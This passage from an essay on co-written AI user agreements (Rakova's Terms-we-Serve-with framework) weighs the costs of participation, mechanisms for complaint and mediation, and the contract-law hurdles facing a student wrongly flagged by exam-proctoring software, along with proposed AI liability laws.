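At $50 for a one-hour session, the 15,000 places would cost $750,000. Moderators and translators would add a good deal, as would the longer sessions needed to draft clauses, since an hour at Kwanele produced only themes. A large AI company could still afford several times $750,000.

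Getting changes approved is the bigger obstacle. If all 200 settings share one agreement and each workshop has a 99% chance of approving a change, independently of the others, the chance that all approve is about 13%. With ten sector workshops, it is about 90%. The company could instead let each setting keep its own terms, but it would have to maintain up to 200 versions and run its product differently under each.

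Drafting by sector cuts the number of places by 95% but loses local knowledge. If each person comes from only one setting, 15 seats leave at least five of the 20 settings unrepresented. A rural clinic with poor internet access may have to accept terms that suit city hospitals. The mixed arrangement in the last row keeps some local drafting with 15% of the full number of places, but someone has to decide which 20 settings are special. If the company decides, it can leave out the settings most likely to object.

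### Whether participation is worth the cost

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, doubts that such efforts are worthwhile even when the resources for them are available. He argues that broad participation in AI governance requires resources in a way that itself leads to injustice, duplicates existing institutions, and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

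Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, reconstruct Himmelreich's argument that participation needs a strong justification because it is slow and expensive and may lead to worse decisions. Coercive power or pervasive effects on people's lives could justify it. Himmelreich thinks AI provides neither, because any coercion comes from institutions that were already coercive, such as courts, and the pervasive effects come from the structure of society.

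They reply that people in modern societies can no longer opt out of AI, since hospitals, banks and courts all use it. They also argue that nobody can neatly separate a system's effects from those of the society around it, because developers build values into it, for instance by choosing a definition of fairness.

The reply works better for some systems than for others. Students under compulsory exam proctoring and people whose benefits depend on an algorithm cannot opt out, but someone who dislikes a photo-editing app can delete it. Maas and Moreno Inglés acknowledge that they use "coercion" more broadly than usual, and coercion in that sense could justify public participation in almost any widespread technology. The burden would be easiest to defend if companies and public bodies reserved full community drafting for systems that people cannot avoid.

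In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions. But some supporters of participation partly agree with Himmelreich. Birhane and colleagues hold that participatory exercises run by private companies cannot replace democratic politics, and that democratic institutions are better placed to make some decisions and put them into law.

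Maas and Moreno Inglés also agree with Himmelreich that participation alone is not enough. They compare a developer who chooses to consult people to a benevolent dictator, who may treat his subjects well but can stop whenever he likes. The EU's AI Act does little to change this, because its recitals call for involving stakeholders only "when relevant" or "where appropriate".

They want the law to require an independent person or body, trained in stakeholder inclusion, to take part in the design process, suggest whom to invite, and check that developers took participants' input into account. Developers would have to disclose what participants told them and what they did with it, and participants could contest the result. This would fix a weakness in Rakova's procedure, in which the company chooses the drafters, but it would add to the cost.

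Their other proposal is to change who owns AI, for example through cooperatives that belong to workers and users. Members could write the terms without a company's permission because they would control the company. This is realistic for a small service like GRIT's, but much less so for a foundation model. Maas and Moreno Inglés themselves say that massive computing power gives the largest companies their advantage, and they do not explain how a cooperative would pay for it.

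## Refusal, complaint and mediation, and whether co-written terms can be enforced

Most people use AI systems that belong to someone else, so they need a way to object when one harms them. The last three dimensions of the Terms-we-Serve-with framework (refusal, complaint and disclosure-centred mediation) are supposed to provide one.

### From saying no to receiving an apology

People can refuse before any harm occurs. Rakova and colleagues take the term "informed refusal" from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin. Informed consent treats information as a step towards permission, whereas informed refusal assumes from the start that people may well decline. The drafters should therefore state in the agreement how people can decline at any time.

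People can also refuse as a group. The 2023 article's examples are community-led audits and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding faults. These are odd examples because neither lets a group switch off a feature or leave together. An audit gives the group evidence for demanding a change, but the company still decides whether to make it.

The sample clauses in Rakova's October 2023 post have the same gap. They let users "opt-out or refuse any specific term" and then explain why, but the company does not promise to keep serving them without the term they refused.

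Complaint is for people who have already suffered harm. Since nobody can foresee every failure, the drafters agree in advance how the company will respond to one. Each report goes to an archive run by a third party, so the company cannot quietly lose it and the third party can compare it with others. One student's complaint about exam software may look like a glitch, but 200 from students with the same disability suggest a design fault.

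Rakova's sample clause leaves the name of the independent forum blank and does not oblige the company to accept what the forum finds.

People who investigate a fault may also need protection from the company's own terms. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, cite Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 models, which forbade users to circumvent safety measures, with no exception for good-faith research. Someone who tested a model to support a complaint could have broken it. A co-written agreement could easily include such an exception.

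Mediation starts with disclosure, but Rakova and colleagues argue that disclosure alone is not enough because the company largely decides what to reveal. The two sides therefore choose the mediator together. The process is modeled on responses to medical error, after which both patients and doctors say they want an explanation and an apology.

The comparison with medicine leaves out the pressure on the hospital. A patient who receives an apology can often still sue, and a regulator may discipline the doctor, so the hospital has good reason to take mediation seriously. A user who has waived her claims against an AI company has much less to bargain with, and may get an apology instead of compensation. Rakova and her co-authors concede that justice requires not only an apology but also money and other resources, and laws and institutions that can guarantee the harm will not happen again.

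### What the veto and the computable contract would have added

The veto and the computable contract in the 2022 manifesto were stronger tools, at least on paper. Under the veto, the fictional MetaForest might have to retire a model if changes in the surrounding ecosystem made it biased.

Rakova and colleagues distinguish the computable contract from the smart contracts already used in carbon markets, which carry out transactions automatically. MetaForest's contract only checks compliance. A failed check would show that the company had broken a term, but it would not stop the system or pay the farmer.

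The computable contract would therefore have provided evidence, and the veto the power to act on it. The 2023 version omits both but keeps the reporting of harm and the apology, which were already in the manifesto.

The veto was also only a promise, so the loss is smaller than it looks. If MetaForest had ignored it, the community would have had to go to court unless someone outside the company could switch the system off, and the manifesto does not describe such a switch. Companies do have this kind of power over their users. Henderson and Lemley note that the provider of a closed model can enforce its terms without a court by deleting a user's account.

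Levy (2017), in *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart*, raises a more basic problem with putting contracts into code. The parties have to specify every condition in advance, in a form a computer can test, but people often leave terms vague on purpose. Levy cites a 1963 study by Stewart Macaulay, who found that businessmen left many terms open even in large deals, because they expected to keep working together and insisting on detail could suggest distrust.

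Levy was writing about smart contracts, but Rakova's compliance checks need specified terms just as much. If exam software flags 6% of disabled students for possible cheating and 2% of the rest, a script can detect the gap, but it can't count the wrong flags until someone decides who cheated, which is what the students and the university disagree about.

Levy also worries that automatic enforcement can hurt poor people, as when a lender remotely disables the car of a borrower who misses a payment. This concern applies less to MetaForest, where the code checks the company, and Levy accepts that automation could help weaker parties who cannot afford to enforce their rights in court. The computable contract was probably worth keeping for promises that software can measure, with complaints used for the rest.

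### A wrongly flagged student

Rakova and colleagues do not follow their example of exam-proctoring software into a dispute, so the details here are invented.

Suppose an American university and its software vendor co-write their agreement with students. The vendor promises to "treat students fairly" and to have a person review every flag before the university sees it. A student with a tic keeps looking away from her screen. The software flags her, nobody reviews the flag, and the university withholds her grade for two months. She loses a paid internship worth $3,000.

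She is not a party to the agreement, which only the university and the vendor signed. Henderson and Lemley explain that a contract binds only its parties. They are discussing AI companies that want to enforce terms against outsiders, but the same rule, called privity, also generally prevents outsiders from enforcing a contract.

American law makes an exception for intended beneficiaries. Under section 302 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential 1981 summary of American contract law, a third party can enforce a promise if the contracting parties intended her to benefit from it. The students' part in the drafting would be good evidence of that intention. But companies often include a clause excluding third-party rights, which could defeat a student's claim. England's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 contains a similar exception, which companies can also exclude.

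If she had to click "I agree" before the exam, she has a contract with the vendor, but on the vendor's terms, including any waivers.

Levy notes, citing the Restatement, that American courts do not enforce contracts whose material terms are vague. "Treat students fairly" may well be too vague to enforce. The promise of human review is much clearer, but to show that the vendor broke it, the student has to prove that nobody carried out the review.

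The evidence may be hard to get. Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an analysis of EU law, that the organisation that must explain an automated decision often lacks the records to do so. Its systems often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version or thresholds behind a particular result. The same technical problem could arise in the United States, where the university might not know why the software flagged her.

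The internship she lost has a monetary value, but her distress is harder to claim for. Under the Restatement, a court usually awards nothing for distress alone when someone breaks a contract, and she would also have to prove her losses with reasonable certainty.

The vendor's terms may exclude much of what remains, because users commonly waive such claims. Rakova's sample clause is much more favorable to users because it excludes indirect and punitive damages only "to the extent that there is no demonstrable harm". Read literally, the exclusion no longer applies once the student demonstrates harm. Few vendors' lawyers would accept that, and both sides could dispute what "demonstrable" means.

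Many standard contracts forbid class actions and send disputes to arbitration, a private hearing that usually ends in a binding decision. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrides a California rule that had made many such bans on class actions unenforceable. Without a class action, a student with a $3,000 claim may struggle to find a lawyer who will take it.

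Rakova's sample terms also provide that any dispute "will be resolved through arbitration or mediation". Mediation works only if both sides agree to settle. If the vendor refuses, the student can go to arbitration but, on a literal reading, not to court. The manifesto justifies this on the grounds that courts are complex and opaque and often harm the people who turn to them. That is a good reason to try mediation first, but not to give up the right to sue. European law is more protective. A 1993 EU directive on consumer contracts lists terms that hinder a consumer's access to the courts among those that may be unfair.

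She probably cares most about getting the university to clear the record it keeps on her. American courts usually award money for a broken contract and order a party to act only when money would be inadequate.

Mediation could do better, because the vendor could admit that the software failed, and the university could drop the case and stop using eye tracking on students with tics. This is the best argument for the framework's fifth dimension, although mediation would require both the university and the vendor to take part.

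Even if she succeeds, the vendor and the university could remove the promise of human review before the next exams. Under Section 311 of the Restatement, contracting parties can generally change a promise to a third party until that person relies on it, sues over it or accepts it at their request. The parties can also agree in advance not to change it. A university could therefore make the promise harder to withdraw by formally asking students to accept it.

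Students who are parties to the vendor's terms have a different protection, against changes made without notice. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), a federal appeals court held that a company could not bind a customer to new terms by posting them online without notice. The ruling does not stop a company from giving notice and telling the customer to accept the new terms or leave.

Careful drafting could remove several of these obstacles:

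| Obstacle | Clause that would help |
|---|---|
| Students did not sign the agreement. | It names students as beneficiaries who can enforce it. |
| The promise is vague, or the evidence is missing. | The vendor has two days to review a flag and must give the student the records. |
| Her losses are hard to prove. | The vendor pays a reasonable fixed sum for each flag it fails to review. |
| She cannot go to court or join a class action. | Mediation comes first, but she can still do both. |
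| Money does not clear her record. | The university pauses its case during mediation and corrects any error. |
| The signatories can change the terms. | Changes to these promises need the students' approval. |

Rakova's sample terms contain none of these clauses. The manifesto did include community approval for changes, which would have covered the last row.

### Why a vendor would sign

A company has little obvious reason to accept clauses that cost it money, and AI companies' record with their own terms is discouraging. Henderson and Lemley found in 2024 that no model creator had gone to court for money or an injunction over its terms of use, although people had openly used image generators to make fake intimate pictures that the terms prohibited. These terms restrict users rather than companies, but if companies do not enforce socially useful rules that they wrote themselves, they are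 unlikely to volunteer for rules that others can enforce against them.

The best reply is that some customers have bargaining power. A university can refuse to buy the software, and a group of universities could make the clauses in the table a condition of any purchase. Zoom already gives large customers separate contracts. However, a university buys the software to catch cheating, and some of these clauses would slow its disciplinary process. It may not bargain hard for students unless they have a say in the purchase.

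Even a term that no court would enforce can influence what people do. Levy describes American universities that kept speech codes after the Supreme Court had made clear that such codes were unconstitutional, partly because the codes expressed a commitment. A published promise of human review would similarly give students and journalists something to hold the vendor to. But unenforceable terms often harm the weaker party, as when a tenant obeys an invalid lease clause because she believes it is binding.

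Levy suggests that informal pressure works best between people who expect to keep dealing with each other, or who belong to a community where reputation matters. That describes GRIT (formerly Kwanele) fairly well, since women will not report violence through an app they distrust. But it describes a proctoring vendor poorly, because its customers are universities and students rarely deal with it again.

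### Standard terms, public archives and liability laws

Other approaches are meant to fix parts of the same problem without co-writing each agreement with the people it affects. The non-profit Tech Matters is developing the Better Deal for Data, a set of principles for using data for social good, modelled on open-source and Creative Commons licences. Tech Matters' *What's Dogfood Got to Do with It?* describes a trial on its own Terraso service, whose apps help farmers and community leaders manage land.

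Over five months, staff and volunteer lawyers rewrote Terraso's terms to match eight draft commitments, giving sections plain headings such as "The Services May Not Last Forever". A standard like this could spare other organisations much of the drafting. But Tech Matters describes the work as a collaboration with lawyers, not with farmers, and chose the terms itself. It also declares only its "intention and belief" that the terms meet the commitments, which is weaker than a promise to meet them. The test provides little evidence about companies whose profits depend on using people's data.

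Open Terms Archive helps people see when terms change. Companies give the same kind of document different names, such as "Terms of Use" and "Terms of Service", which makes them difficult to track and compare. Open Terms Archive's *Terms types* explains how the project sorts these documents into standard categories for journalists, researchers, regulators and others. Such an archive could have exposed Zoom's March 2023 change sooner, but it would not have given anyone the power to block it. It also would not help much in the student's case if the university and the vendor kept their agreement private.

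Legislation could help her more directly, because she would not need a contract. Henderson and Lemley prefer statutes and tort law to private terms. Tort law covers wrongs even between people who have no contract. Companies impose their terms alone, whereas laws go through a political process.

Members of the US Congress have proposed several AI liability bills. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties without overriding stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, reported in October in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, but neither draft has become law.

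A right to sue would remove the privity problem, but the student might still lose. A wrong flag may not count as an "unintended action", since the software is meant to flag students. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the Senate, would generally require anyone alleging a defective design to prove that a reasonable alternative could have reduced the foreseeable risk, according to the text on congress.wiki. The student would need an expert to show that another way of tracking eye movements would have worked better, and probably access to the vendor's technical records.

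The advocacy group Future of Life Institute (2026) wants strict liability, under which victims need not prove negligence or a defect. It argues that victims cannot prove these when the evidence is kept inside developers' laboratories. Its argument concerns catastrophes such as an AI-assisted bioweapon, so it does not clearly extend to exam software. But the institute also observes that large developers use contracts to shift liability onto smaller businesses. If the vendor built its product on another company's model, it might have to pay for all the harm the model's mistakes cause.

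Statutes can also require particular contract terms. California's AI Transparency Act requires companies that license out their generative AI systems to oblige licensees, by contract, to keep the systems able to label their output as AI-made. The company must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled this capability. Henderson and Lemley doubt that companies can enforce such licences, partly because copyright may not protect the models.

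That doubt would not apply to a vendor's promise to review flags, which does not depend on copyright. Rakova and colleagues ask policymakers to support relational user agreements when they regulate contracts, but don't specify how. Policymakers could, for example, require every proctoring contract to include human review and let students enforce that requirement. Students and universities could then negotiate details such as how quickly a person must review a flag, but the vendor could not remove the review.
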